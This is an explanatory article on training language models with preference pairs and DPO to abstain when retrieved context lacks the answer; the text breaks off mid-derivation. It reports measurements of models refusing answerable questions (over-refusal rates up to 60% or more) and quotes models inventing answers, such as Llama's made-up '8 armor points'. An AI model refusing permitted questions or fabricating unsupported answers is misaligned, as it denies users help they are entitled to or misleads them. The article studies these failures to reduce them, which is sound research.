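# Training Language Models with Preference Pairs to Abstain When the Context Is Insufficient

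## Insufficient context, abstention and over-refusal

Language models often receive a question along with context for answering it, such as passages from a search, a contract, an image, or a list of software tools. Sometimes the context lacks the information needed to answer. The model can then abstain, which means responding that it cannot answer from what it has, or it can answer anyway. Models answer anyway often enough that developers train them not to. One way to do this is with preference pairs, each of which contains two responses to the same question and context, with a label for the better one. The better response is the answer when the context is sufficient and the abstention when it is not.

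A question about the video game *Minecraft* shows what can happen without such training. In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) let models search a copy of the game's wiki from 31 March 2025. One question was how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is 4, but the wiki has documented the item only since July 2025, and the search returned passages listing leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor.

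Google's Gemma 4 31B abstained: "The provided context does not contain the answer." Alibaba's Qwen3 32B declared that copper horse armor is "not a recognized item in the game", put its value at 0 points and offered the figure for golden armor instead. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B invented a number, 8 points. (Llama had no passages when it did this. With them, it abstained.)

Qwen's response looks a little like a refusal, and some definitions would count it as one. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) defines abstention as refusal to answer a query and lists refuting the query as one way to express it. Thakur and colleagues score such a response separately, as a premise denial. Their rule is better for this question because a wiki from March 2025 that doesn't mention an item cannot establish that the item doesn't exist on the day the user asks. A player who owns the armor will notice the mistake,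 but a software agent that uses the answer may not. The right response is different when the context contradicts the question. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) includes questions that presuppose something the documents rule out, such as a company's nonexistent "Mars division", and the expected response is a refusal that names the false premise.

Real responses also mix the types. A model may write that it can't answer and then guess, which the survey calls partial abstention. In *DECLINECRAFT*, a language model sorted the responses, and 96% of its labels in a sample matched the majority of three human annotators. Most of the disagreements concerned responses that open with an abstention and then deny the premise.

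### Where a response comes from

A language model generates a response one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token given the context, the question and the response so far. The probability of the whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Because this product becomes tiny, researchers instead add the natural logarithms of the probabilities to get the response's log-probability. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.09 and a log-probability of −2.41. A log-probability closer to zero means the response is more likely. No token's logarithm is above zero, so long responses tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones. This matters when comparing a one-line refusal with a paragraph-long answer.

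For the horse-armor question, a model assigns one log-probability to "the context does not contain the answer" and another to "8 armor points". Fine-tuning changes these values by training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, which adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the log-probability of one target response per example, while preference training adjusts the difference between the log-probabilities of two responses.

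A model's parametric knowledge is what it can recall from its weights without any context. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplements this knowledge by searching for passages and placing them in the context. These passages are often on the right topic but lack the needed fact, as with the four other kinds of horse armor. Retrieval can make a model abstain less or more. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and on 52% with it. In *DECLINECRAFT*, retrieval made nearly every model abstain more on unanswerable questions. The two results are compatible, since passages that do help ought to reduce abstention.

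### Two standards of answerability

Before anyone can call a refusal correct, someone has to decide whether the question was answerable. Researchers use two standards.

Under the first standard, only the documents count. *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (Song, Sim and colleagues, 2024) calls a question answerable if some of the retrieved documents entail at least one claim of the reference answer. A model that answers correctly from memory when the documents don't support the answer has made an error, which the paper calls over-responsiveness. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) applies this standard to law. One of its questions is whether a judge must dismiss a juror who knows the defendant. The retrieved passage permits the court to dismiss a juror who cannot be impartial but does not require it, so the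 better response is "No" with that explanation, and the worse one is a refusal. When the researchers remove the relevant passages, abstention becomes the preferred response, even over a fluent answer.

The second standard also takes the model's own knowledge into account. *Divide-Then-Align* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2025) sorts questions into four groups according to whether the model can answer without passages and whether the passages contain the answer. It tests the model's knowledge by sampling several answers with no context and checking whether the share of correct ones exceeds a threshold. The model should say that it doesn't know only when neither its own knowledge nor the passages supply the answer. *DECLINECRAFT* uses this standard too, so its questions concern items newer than both the wiki copy and, as far as its makers could establish, the models' training data.

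Many labels depend on whether the model may answer from memory or only from the documents. Sun and colleagues sorted 11,108 TriviaQA questions for Llama-2-13B. The passages were insufficient for 4,630 of them, but the model could answer 1,978 of those from memory. Under a documents-only rule, the model would have to refuse all 4,630.

Joren and colleagues separate whether the context is sufficient from whether the model should answer. They define sufficiency as a property of the context alone. A context is sufficient if it supports some plausible answer, whether or not that answer is true. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the context also includes the fact that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille. Their ideal model, however, answers whenever the context *together with* its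 parametric knowledge is enough. The leading models they tested gave correct answers in 35–62% of cases with insufficient context. Some of these were lucky guesses on yes/no questions, but a model that refused to answer whenever the context was insufficient would still lose many good answers.

Both standards are reasonable, depending on the application. The first suits a law firm that needs to trace every statement to a file, but Song and colleagues concede in a footnote that many other applications expect the model to use what it knows. A general assistant, for example, is of little use if it won't name the capital of France because the search returned irrelevant pages.

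A label based only on the documents also holds for every model, whereas one that includes parametric knowledge holds only for the model it was made for. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat to say "I don't know" when it lacked the answer to a question asked without context. When the labels came from its own answers, the model refused a question it could answer in 19% of all cases. When they came from two other models' answers, that rose to 28% and 36%. Part of the rise is probably because the other models' label sets also contained more "I don't know" targets.

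The copper horse armor question is unanswerable under either standard. For many other questions, a refusal is correct under one standard but counts as over-refusal under the other, so refusal rates from studies with different standards are not directly comparable.

### Two rates and the separation between them

Given a standard for which questions are answerable, two rates describe when a model refuses. The correct-refusal rate is the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstains. The false-refusal rate, which measures over-refusal, is the share of answerable questions on which it abstains.

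Neither the correct-refusal rate nor the false-refusal rate alone measures how well a model judges when to refuse, because a model can score perfectly on the first by refusing everything and on the second by never refusing. On the single-document part of *RefusalBench*, for example, Muhamed and colleagues found that GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made but also refused over 60% of the answerable questions.

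Combining the rates into one accuracy figure doesn't solve the problem, because it depends on the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. The table below compares three invented models and counts a decision as right if the model refuses an unanswerable question or attempts an answerable one.

| Correct-refusal rate | False-refusal rate | Right decisions, 10% unanswerable | Right decisions, 50% unanswerable | Right decisions, 90% unanswerable | Separation |
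|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 62% | 70% | 78% | 1.09 |
| 95% | 71% | 36% | 62% | 88% | 1.09 |
| 80% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 1.68 |

The 95%/71% model scores best on a test made up mostly of unanswerable questions, and by far the worst on a test with few of them. An even mix can also mislead, because models that behave very differently can get nearly the same score. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two models with balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64 on a test of when to call a software tool. One rarely called the tool, even when it should have, and the other called it on most examples.

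The last column comes from signal-detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how observers pick out faint signals. Suppose that a model has, for each question, some internal amount of evidence that the question is unanswerable, and that it refuses when this evidence exceeds a threshold. The evidence varies from question to question in a bell curve, and the curve for unanswerable questions sits higher than the curve for answerable ones. Separation, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centers of the two curves in units of their spread:

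d′ = z(correct-refusal rate) − z(false-refusal rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. It is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

For the model with rates of 80% and 40%, the formula gives 0.84 − (−0.25) = 1.09. For the one with 95% and 71%, it gives 1.64 − 0.55 = 1.09. Both z-values are 0.80 higher for the second model, as they would be if the threshold dropped by 0.80 and the curves stayed where they are. The second model therefore refuses more but is no better at telling the two kinds of question apart. The model with 80% and 20% has the same correct-refusal rate as the first but a separation of 1.68, so it discriminates better. Another measure, the criterion, is minus half the sum of the two z-values and gives the threshold's position; a lower criterion means more refusing.

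*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on pairs of tasks, one feasible and one with a defect that should make the agent stop, such as a missing tool. Adding a strict instruction to refuse or ask whenever a check failed raised Claude Opus 4.7's correct-refusal rate from 79.0% to 92.9%, but it also raised the false-refusal rate from 18.8% to 40.7%. Testing only the defective tasks would have shown the improvement and missed the increase in false refusals. Separation barely changed, from 1.73 to 1.77, and the share of pairs on which the model handled both tasks correctly fell from 59.1% to 51.2%.

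This is not a law about instructions, though. The same text raised Gemini 3 Flash's separation from 1.49 to 1.90, with correct refusals going from 44.0% to 75.1% and false ones only from 5.4% to 11.5%. (The strict instruction drew on full knowledge of the kinds of defect in the test, which may have helped.)

Separation has limits of its own:

- The formula assumes that both bell curves have the same spread. If they don't, d′ can change somewhat when only the threshold moves.
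- It becomes infinite when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, so researchers apply a small correction, as does *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), which uses the same measures for safety refusals, meaning refusals on grounds of harm.
- It is noisy. With 263 pairs of tasks, the 95% interval for the best model in *AgentAbstain* ran from 1.81 to 2.38, so a gain of 0.1 on a test of that size is weak evidence of anything.
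- It ignores whether the attempted answers are right. A model can hold its separation while its answers get worse, and for that one needs a separate accuracy figure.

### Why developers turned to preference pairs

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to refuse when the context is insufficient. Results like the one for Opus are one reason not to rely on this instruction alone, and small models can respond to it more crudely. *Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization* (Maniyar, Singh and Reddy, 2026) found that such an instruction made a one-billion-parameter model refuse over half of the questions whose context was sufficient.

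The next step was SFT on refusals, which tended to make models refuse questions they could answer. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, Llama-2-7b-chat correctly answered 37.36% of all test questions when prompted to admit ignorance, but only 28.57% after SFT on its own "I don't know" set. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, trace this over-refusal to two conflicts in the training data. First, questions that the model represents almost identically can have opposite targets, an answer for one and "I don't know" for the other. Second, the model's knowledge shifts during training, so it may become able to answer a question for which the training target is still a refusal. Both experiments concern knowledge in the weights, without documents. Joren and colleagues saw something similar with retrieved passages, where fine-tuning Mistral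 3 on "I don't know" examples could increase abstention but reduce correct answers.

Unlike an SFT example, a preference pair shows the model what to avoid, and a balanced set of pairs penalizes both needless refusals and unsupported answers. Cheng and colleagues found that preference training recovered most of the lost answers, and on TriviaQA the model gained more than had been lost. But if a model answers more after one kind of training and refuses more after another, the training may simply have shifted its threshold for answering each time. Three models that developers had fine-tuned to abstain showed roughly this pattern in *DECLINECRAFT*, refusing correctly more often but attempting fewer answerable questions.

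The question is whether preference training makes a model better at separating insufficient from sufficient context or only moves it along the same trade-off between correct abstention and over-refusal. Suppose a model abstains on 80% of questions with insufficient context and 40% of questions with sufficient context. Better separation could change these rates to 80% and 20%, while moving along the same trade-off could change them to 95% and 71%.

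## How the preference pairs are built

Preference training makes one response in each pair, the chosen response, more likely relative to the other, the rejected response. Maniyar and colleagues built their pairs in about the simplest way possible. They had 1,918 training questions about Australian court judgments, each with its source passage and a reference answer, and they made two pairs from every question:

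| Context | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| The question's own passage | The reference answer | "Given context is not sufficient to answer." |
| A random passage from an unrelated document | "Given context is not sufficient to answer." | The reference answer |

The first row is an answer pair, in which the answer is preferred to the refusal, and the second is a refusal pair, in which the refusal is preferred. Together they are mirrored pairs because they have the same question and the same two responses, but different contexts and opposite preferences.

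A model can't get both pairs right by refusing more often, because that helps with one pair and hurts with the other. It also can't memorize which questions to refuse, because each question appears in both pairs and only the context in the prompt differs. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) uses the same design for software tools. When a required tool is missing, the chosen response is an honest abstention and the rejected one is an invented tool call. When the tool is available, correct use of it is chosen over a needless refusal.

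The recipe has three weaknesses. It relies on every passage in the dataset containing the answer to its question. A random passage may be so far off topic that a model can detect the mismatch without much reading. The rejected answer in the second row is the correct one, which the model would rarely have produced without the right passage anyway. Other developers handle each of these points differently.

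### Checking whether the context suffices

When the context comes from a search engine, someone has to check whether it contains the answer. The simplest check is to search the documents for the answer's text, but this fails easily. Song and colleagues give the example of a question about how many state parks Virginia has, with the reference answer 38. One retrieved document mentions 30 National Park Service units and 38 miles of the Appalachian Trail. It doesn't give the number of state parks, but a string match marks the question as answerable because "38" appears in the text.

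Their method, Trust-Align, therefore adds a second check. When a document contains the answer string, an entailment model, which predicts whether one text implies another, checks the document together with the question and the answer. If it finds no entailment, the document counts as not giving the answer, despite the match. When the string is absent, the method skips the entailment model to save computation, so a document that gives the answer in other words also counts as not giving it.

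The second check changes many labels. Song and colleagues labelled two of their test sets with and without it. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, 779 of 948 questions counted as answerable under string matching alone, and adding the entailment model cut this to 610. On QAMPARI, whose answers are lists of entities, it cut the count from 586 of 1,000 to 295. If the entailment model is right about these questions, a developer who relied on string matching alone would build many pairs that rank an unsupported answer above a correct refusal.

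Trust-Align counts a question as answerable if the documents support at least one claim in the reference answer. The chosen response leaves out any unsupported claims, so the model learns to give a partial answer rather than refuse when the documents support only some of the claims.

In Divide-Then-Align (DTA), Sun and colleagues use GPT-4o as the judge. It receives the question, the reference answer and the passages, and returns 1 if the passages contain or directly imply the answer and 0 if they don't. On 100 examples, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three human annotators 93% of the time, compared with 76% for matching the answer's text. With so few examples, GPT-4o's true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 97%. One disagreement was over a question about what money to take to the Bahamas. The passage mentioned that the government introduced Bahamian dollar notes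 in 1966, which GPT-4o judged to imply the answer, while the humans wanted an explicit statement.

These errors matter more in preference data than in a test set, where they only make the score less accurate. If the judge overlooks an answer in the passages and the model doesn't know it either, the preferred and rejected responses are swapped, and the pair trains the model to refuse a question it should answer.

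Both of these checks need a reference answer. Joren and colleagues define sufficiency in a way that doesn't depend on which answer is true, so their "autorater", a language model that labels contexts as sufficient or insufficient, could label contexts for questions that nobody has answered yet. It outputs only yes or no, and they list a graded score as future work.

DTA's second label records whether the model can answer from memory. Sun and colleagues sample ten answers and count the question as known only if all ten are correct, so a question the model gets right nine times out of ten counts as unknown. For this check they do match the answer's text, citing earlier work in which such matching agreed with human judgment about 90% of the time. They acknowledge that a different prompt could change which questions the model seems to know. The strict rule keeps lucky guesses out of the known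 group, but it puts facts the model recalls only some of the time into the unknown group, where DTA may train the model to refuse.

(Labels of this kind aren't specific to preference pairs. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) also sorts questions by what the model and its passages know, but uses the result to choose a single target for SFT, either a correct answer or a refusal.)

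In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) object to training abstention into a model at all. They argue that the training signal depends on which answers the model gets right, so the model learns the limits of its own knowledge rather than how to judge the evidence. They would have a separate program decide whether to abstain, based only on the question and the passages.

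The objection applies to the half of DTA's labelling that tests the model's memory. It doesn't apply to Trust-Align, which Chen and colleagues name among the methods they criticize, or to the Australian mirrored pairs, because the labels in both depend only on the documents. Their other objection, that developers must repeat the training for every new model, applies to all of these methods.

### Finding contexts that lack the answer

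Refusal pairs need insufficient contexts, and the source of these contexts affects what the model can learn. DTA searches Wikipedia for three passages per question and uses the cases where the passages don't contain the answer. These contexts resemble those the model will be given in use, at least with that search engine.

Trust-Align constructs hard negative contexts. For each question, it retrieves 100 documents and looks for ones that are similar to the documents supporting the answer but don't support any part of it themselves. The passages on other kinds of horse armor in the *Minecraft* example are a hard negative context.

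Similar documents may still contain the answer. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* reduces this risk by removing the whole section around the answer passage. Its source is a handbook on criminal charges in the Australian state of Victoria, split into 4,876 passages. If the answer passage comes from section 5.7.3, for example, the researchers exclude all of section 5.7, since a neighboring passage might state the same rule. They then fill the context with ten other passages, picked at random, by keyword search, or by a search for similar meaning. The sufficient contexts also have ten passages, the answer passage and nine distractors, so the model can't tell from the number of passages whether the context is sufficient.

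This last precaution is necessary because a model may find a shortcut. Chen and colleagues show how with the question of when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. Two passages suffice together: one names Bong Joon-ho as the director and the other gives Bong's year of birth. A researcher can make this context insufficient in three ways:

- Delete the passage with the birth year. This leaves one passage where there were two.
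- Replace it with a passage about an award the film won in 2019. The number of passages stays the same, but the new one may share fewer words with the question.
- Keep both passages and ask *where* the director was born. Now the wording of the question may give the label away.

Chen and colleagues measured how well such clues alone predict the label. They compared sufficient and insufficient versions of the same material and counted how often the sufficient version scored higher on a clue, so an accuracy of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the IIRC dataset, the number of passages alone had an accuracy of 0.891. On HotpotQA, where they had replaced a needed passage with a distractor, they measured how much of the question's important vocabulary each passage covered, and the lowest coverage in the context had an accuracy of 0.941.

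Adding the same 20 passages to both versions hid the vocabulary clue, lowering its score to 0.510. But a classifier given the passages without the question still scored 0.743, so the passages also differed in some other way.

The most relevant result for random contexts comes from SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Counting how many of a question's words appeared in the passage scored 0.993 when the unanswerable questions were about something unrelated to the passage, but only 0.573 when annotators had written them about that passage.

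This audit examined tests, but a clue that gives away the label can also affect training. A random passage from another court judgment usually shares few names and facts with the question. A model could then get both mirrored pairs right by checking whether the question and the passage are about the same case, without checking whether the passage answers the question. It would do well on a test with random passages but could still answer wrongly when the passage is about the right case and lacks the needed fact. Pairs with hard negative contexts make this shortcut less useful, and models perform worse on such contexts.

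With mirrored pairs, a model cannot tell the two sides apart from the question alone, because both sides have the same question. In Chen and colleagues' audit, a classifier that read only the question scored exactly 0.5 on datasets where the two sides shared a question, compared with 0.607 to 0.691 on datasets where the questions differed.

DTA's data doesn't have this protection. Each question comes with a single set of retrieved passages, so it appears only as a question to answer or only as one to abstain on, and the model could learn to say "I don't know" to questions that sound obscure. To some extent this is intended, since DTA is meant to make the model consider whether it knows the answer. Trust-Align has partial protection. It combines each question with about seven sets of documents on average, some sufficient and some not, but a later filtering step may keep only the sufficient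 sets or only the insufficient ones.

### Choosing the two responses

In the Australian data, both responses are fixed in advance. DTA has a more elaborate scheme, which depends on where the answer can be found:

| Source of the answer | Chosen response | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and passages | Reference answer | "I don't know" |
| Memory only | Reference answer | "I don't know"; a wrong answer the model gave with the passages |
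| Passages only | Reference answer | "I don't know"; a wrong answer the model gave with the passages; a wrong answer it gave without them |
| Neither | "I don't know" | A wrong answer the model gave with the passages; a wrong answer it gave without them; the reference answer |

The "I don't know" response is always the same short text. Sun and colleagues have the model itself answer questions with and without the passages, and use any wrong answers as rejected responses.

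Each wrong answer reflects a particular failure. In the "memory only" group, the model can answer correctly without the passages, so a wrong answer given with them means that irrelevant text caused the error. In the "passages only" group, a wrong answer given with the passages means that the model failed to use them. A wrong answer given without them reflects an error in the model's memory that the passages could correct, and rejecting it trains the model to rely on the passages over its memory.

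Every pair in the *Context-DPO* dataset (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a response that follows the context with a "stubborn" one that sticks to the model's own knowledge. Both responses are answers, so pairs like these teach a model which source to rely on but not when to abstain.

In the last and oddest entry of DTA's table, neither the model nor the passages have the answer, and DTA rejects even the true answer in favor of "I don't know". For the copper horse armor question, that would mean training the model away from the correct "4 armor points" as well as the incorrect "8 armor points".

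Sun and colleagues' reason is that giving correct answers without evidence may encourage unfounded speculation. This concern has some merit. If a model doesn't know a number but gets it right, it has guessed, and the same habit will produce wrong numbers for other questions, which users can't tell from the right ones.

But this is mainly a reason not to *reward* the true answer, and leaving it out of the pairs would be enough for that. Rejecting it has drawbacks. Because of the strict ten-out-of-ten rule, the "neither" group includes questions that the model usually gets right, and the training makes it less likely to give those correct answers. If GPT-4o has missed the answer in the passages, the training also makes the model less likely to give an answer that the passages support. When the model can't answer a question, the true answer is already very unlikely, so rejecting it probably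 changes little. Sun and colleagues don't test a version that leaves the true answer out of the pairs.

If the model must answer only from the documents, rejecting the true answer is easier to defend, because any answer the documents don't support is an error, even if it is true. But in the Australian data, the true answer is the only response the model learns to reject when the context is insufficient, and the data doesn't include the mistakes the model would actually make in that situation.

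### Trust-Align's pipeline

Trust-Align puts the most effort into finding real mistakes. Song and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They grouped the training questions of three datasets into clusters and had a language model rate each cluster from 1 to 7 for how hard its questions are to answer without further information. Sampling mainly from clusters rated 4 or higher gave them about 10,000 questions. (The third dataset, besides ASQA and QAMPARI, was ELI5, which collects requests for simple explanations from the website Reddit.)
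2. They retrieved 100 documents for each question and picked five that covered the reference answer as well as all 100 did.
3. They combined supporting and non-supporting documents in different ways and shuffled their order, which produced 69,503 question-document sets.
4. For the chosen responses in sufficient contexts, GPT-4 joined the supported claims into a natural answer, and a program added citations to the smallest group of documents that covered them. (QAMPARI's answers are lists and needed no rewriting.) For insufficient contexts, the chosen response was a fixed refusal.
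5. To get rejected responses, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7b on the source datasets and ran it on all 69,503 sets. It made no error on 28,518 of them and at least one on the other 40,985.
6. They ranked the faulty responses by severity and kept the top half for both the answerable and the unanswerable questions, which left about 19,000 pairs.

The 40,985 faulty responses consist of 13,067 answers to unanswerable questions, 8,786 refusals of answerable ones, and 19,132 answers with wrong claims, missing claims, or bad citations. In pairs built from the last group, a good answer is preferred to a worse one, which means much of Trust-Align's data isn't about refusing.

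The severity score is a weighted sum. An answer to an unanswerable question scores 0.50, as does a needless refusal. Other responses can score up to 0.40 for inaccurate claims, 0.34 for superfluous citations and 0.26 for citations that don't support the text. A response whose claims are all wrong but whose citations are flawless would score 0.40, which counts as less severe than a needless refusal. If half of its citations were also superfluous, it would score 0.57 and count as more severe.

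The weights 0.40, 0.34 and 0.26 are the three error types' shares of their combined total, so they have little to do with how much harm an error does. The ranking also seems to have no effect on refusal pairs. In the published counts, answers to unanswerable questions are a separate group, so each should get the same 0.50, whether the model invented everything or gave an answer that was nearly supported.

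Keeping only faulty responses has the advantage that every pair corrects a mistake a model actually made. But that model was a fine-tuned Llama-2-7b, and Song and colleagues also used its mistakes to train Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-3.5 models, which may have different weaknesses. DTA takes its wrong answers from the model that is about to be trained, which requires generating new data for each model.

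*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* collects natural mistakes from existing models instead of fine-tuning a model to make them. Four models, with between 14 billion and 744 billion parameters, responded to 100 questions in six contexts each, three sufficient and three insufficient. Another model labelled the 2,400 responses. The researchers then compared every pair of responses to the same question and context. If the context was insufficient, they preferred an abstention to an answer and applied no other criterion. If it was sufficient, they preferred an answer to an abstention, and between two answers they preferred the one more faithful to the passages, breaking ties by correctness and then by completeness.

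Of the 3,600 comparisons, 1,220 produced a preference pair. The other 2,380 were ties, which yielded no pair. In 610 of the pairs an answer was preferred to a refusal, in 347 a refusal was preferred to an answer, and the remaining 263 compared two answers. A pair can contrast an answer with a refusal only if at least one of the four models answered and another refused, so the data concentrates on contexts where the models disagreed. It misses cases where every model makes the same mistake, which may be the ones that most need correcting.

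The dataset's abstention labels look solid. Four judge models agreed on 99.9% of decisions about whether a response attempted an answer or abstained, and on 84.3% of decisions about faithfulness. Rebuilding the pairs from the other judges' labels preserved the direction of 91.7% of them and reversed 1.2%. It turned most of the rest into ties or removed them.

The refusals here also came from the models themselves. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes an experiment with safety refusals that suggests this may matter. At first, the chosen responses were refusals written by people. The model assigned these texts very low probability, and training toward them made it refuse too often and forget other abilities. These side effects didn't occur when the model wrote its own refusals after being instructed to refuse. It is uncertain whether this carries over to insufficient contexts, but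 developers who write one fixed sentence for every refusal take a similar risk.

### What the different pairs contribute

Sun and colleagues retrained their model without parts of the data to show what each part does. They started from RAAT, a version of Llama-2-7b that other researchers had fine-tuned to answer despite irrelevant passages. RAAT never abstained. The test had 3,000 questions, and a refusal counted as correct only if neither the model's memory nor the passages held the answer.

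They report precision and recall instead of false-refusal rates, but the one follows from the other. RAAT answered 46.2% of all test questions correctly, or 70.2% of the answerable ones, so about 66% of the questions were answerable. That makes it possible to calculate the false-refusal rate and the separation for each version:

| Training data | Correct-refusal rate | False-refusal rate | Separation | Answerable questions answered correctly |
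|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 65.0% | 21% | 1.19 | 63.7% |
| Without "memory and passages" | 61.5% | 27% | 0.90 | 54.6% |
| Without "memory only" | 77.7% | 32% | 1.23 | 53.4% |
| Without "passages only" | 58.7% | 23% | 0.94 | 58.5% |
| Without "neither" | 0% | 0% | – | 73.3% |
| Without the model's wrong answers | 38.5% | 5% | 1.37 | 68.5% |
| Labels from passages alone | 77.3% | 33% | 1.18 | 49.4% |
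| Labels from memory alone | 71.1% | 38% | 0.85 | 32.6% |

Each version was trained only once, and with 3,000 questions, sampling error alone is about ±0.1 for each separation, so differences of a few hundredths are too small to interpret. Removing a group also changes the proportion of refusal pairs among those that remain, which affects how often a model refuses.

Pairs that only compare answers don't teach a model to refuse, however good they are. The "neither" group is the only one with refusal pairs, and without that group the model never abstains, like RAAT before it. Song and colleagues saw the same when they left unanswerable questions out of Trust-Align. Llama-2-7b then answered every question in ASQA, compared with 65.3% after training on the full data.

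The model's ability to tell sufficient contexts from insufficient ones appears to come from the two groups with sufficient passages. Removing either one lowers separation from 1.19 to between 0.90 and 0.94. This makes sense, since a model can learn to recognize missing information only if it also sees contexts where the information is present. The "passages only" group is especially informative because the model can't answer from memory, so whether it should answer or refuse depends only on the passages. Without this group, the model also made less use of good passages, correctly answering 45.6% of the questions that had them instead of 52.8%.

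The "memory only" pairs train the model to keep answering from memory when the search fails. When Sun and colleagues removed them, correct answers in these cases fell from 68.9% to 47.9%. The model also refused more questions of both kinds, while separation stayed about the same.

Removing the wrong answers has the most surprising effect. The correct-refusal rate falls from 65.0% to 38.5%, and Sun and colleagues conclude that wrong answers help the model set the boundary between answering and abstaining. But the false-refusal rate also falls, from 21% to 5%, and separation is if anything slightly higher. The wrong answers seem to have made the model more cautious without making it better at distinguishing questions it should answer from those it should refuse. Removing only one type of wrong answer gave correct-refusal rates in between, 48.4% for one type and 52.4% for the other, again with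 separation around 1.2.

Without the wrong answers, each pair sets the reference answer against "I don't know", and the group determines which is preferred. The Australian pairs have the same format, but with mirroring. This simple format may be enough to teach a model when to answer and when to abstain, even if the model abstains less often than its developer would like. The extra caution from including wrong answers can still be useful. With them in the data, 65.5% of the answers the model attempted were correct, compared with 53.8% without them.

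The last two rows test whether DTA needs both of its labels. Sun and colleagues replaced the four groups with a single rule, which they tried in two versions. One preferred the reference answer whenever the passages contained it, and the other whenever the model knew it. Both versions scored worse overall than the full method, but for different reasons. With labels from the passages alone, separation was practically unchanged at 1.18. The model refused more, as expected, because it was trained to refuse questions that it could answer from memory. The test counted those refusals as errors, so the model scored lower than it would have on a test that considered only the documents.

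Labeling the data from memory alone is the worst method for a system that relies on retrieval. The passages have no effect on which response is preferred, so the model is trained to refuse whenever it doesn't already know the answer, even if the passages contain it. Separation dropped to 0.85, and the model answered only 23.1% of the "passages only" questions correctly.

Song and colleagues ran similar but less conclusive tests on Trust-Align, removing in turn the pairs that target refusal errors, wrong answers and bad citations. On ASQA, removing the refusal-error pairs lowered a score from 0 to 100 for deciding when to answer and when to refuse from 66.1 to 63.3. They take this as a sign that such pairs matter. But the score also fell to 63.7 without the wrong-answer pairs and to 63.9 without the bad-citation pairs. On ELI5, it rose slightly in all three cases. The experiment therefore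 doesn't establish that refusal-error pairs improve refusals more than the other pairs do.

They also tried making pairs by having GPT-4 find the errors in a response and correct them with as few changes as possible. Llama-2-7b trained on these pairs scored 1.3 to 4.1 points lower on a combined measure of refusals, answers and citations than it did with pairs from their own pipeline.

More pairs don't necessarily help. DTA performed near its best with 5,000 pairs and got worse with 10,000, which Sun and colleagues attribute to noise in the additional data. With Trust-Align, Llama-3-8b did better on QAMPARI and ELI5 when Song and colleagues kept only the worst quarter of the faulty responses instead of the worst half. They explain that recombining the same documents yields many sets but little new information, so including the milder errors adds data without giving the model much more to learn.

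## The contrastive log-probability objective

To train on preference pairs, a developer needs a loss, which is a formula that turns the model's log-probabilities for a pair into one number for training to reduce. DTA, the Australian court experiment and the tool-use training in *The Reasoning Trap* all use direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). For one pair, the DPO loss is

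L = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

- x is the prompt, which here means the context together with the question.
- y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to response y after prompt x.
- π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training.
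- β is a positive number that sets the scale. A common value is 0.1.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference between two logarithms, so each term measures how far a response's log-probability has moved since training began. The expression inside σ is called the margin:

margin = β × (change for the chosen response − change for the rejected response)

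Before training, the model and its reference are identical, so every pair has a margin of 0 and a loss of −log 0.5 = 0.693. The loss falls as the margin increases.

### Where the loss comes from

DPO is a shortcut for an older two-stage method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, developers first train a reward model to score responses, then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. The second stage maximizes

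average reward r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over the responses the model generates. It is 0 when the two models are identical and grows as they diverge. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. It keeps the model near the kind of text that the reward model can score accurately, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a single high-reward response. (A stock refusal that earns a decent reward everywhere would be an obvious candidate.)

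The derivation has four steps:

1. The model that maximizes this objective has a known form, π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1.
2. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log [π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).
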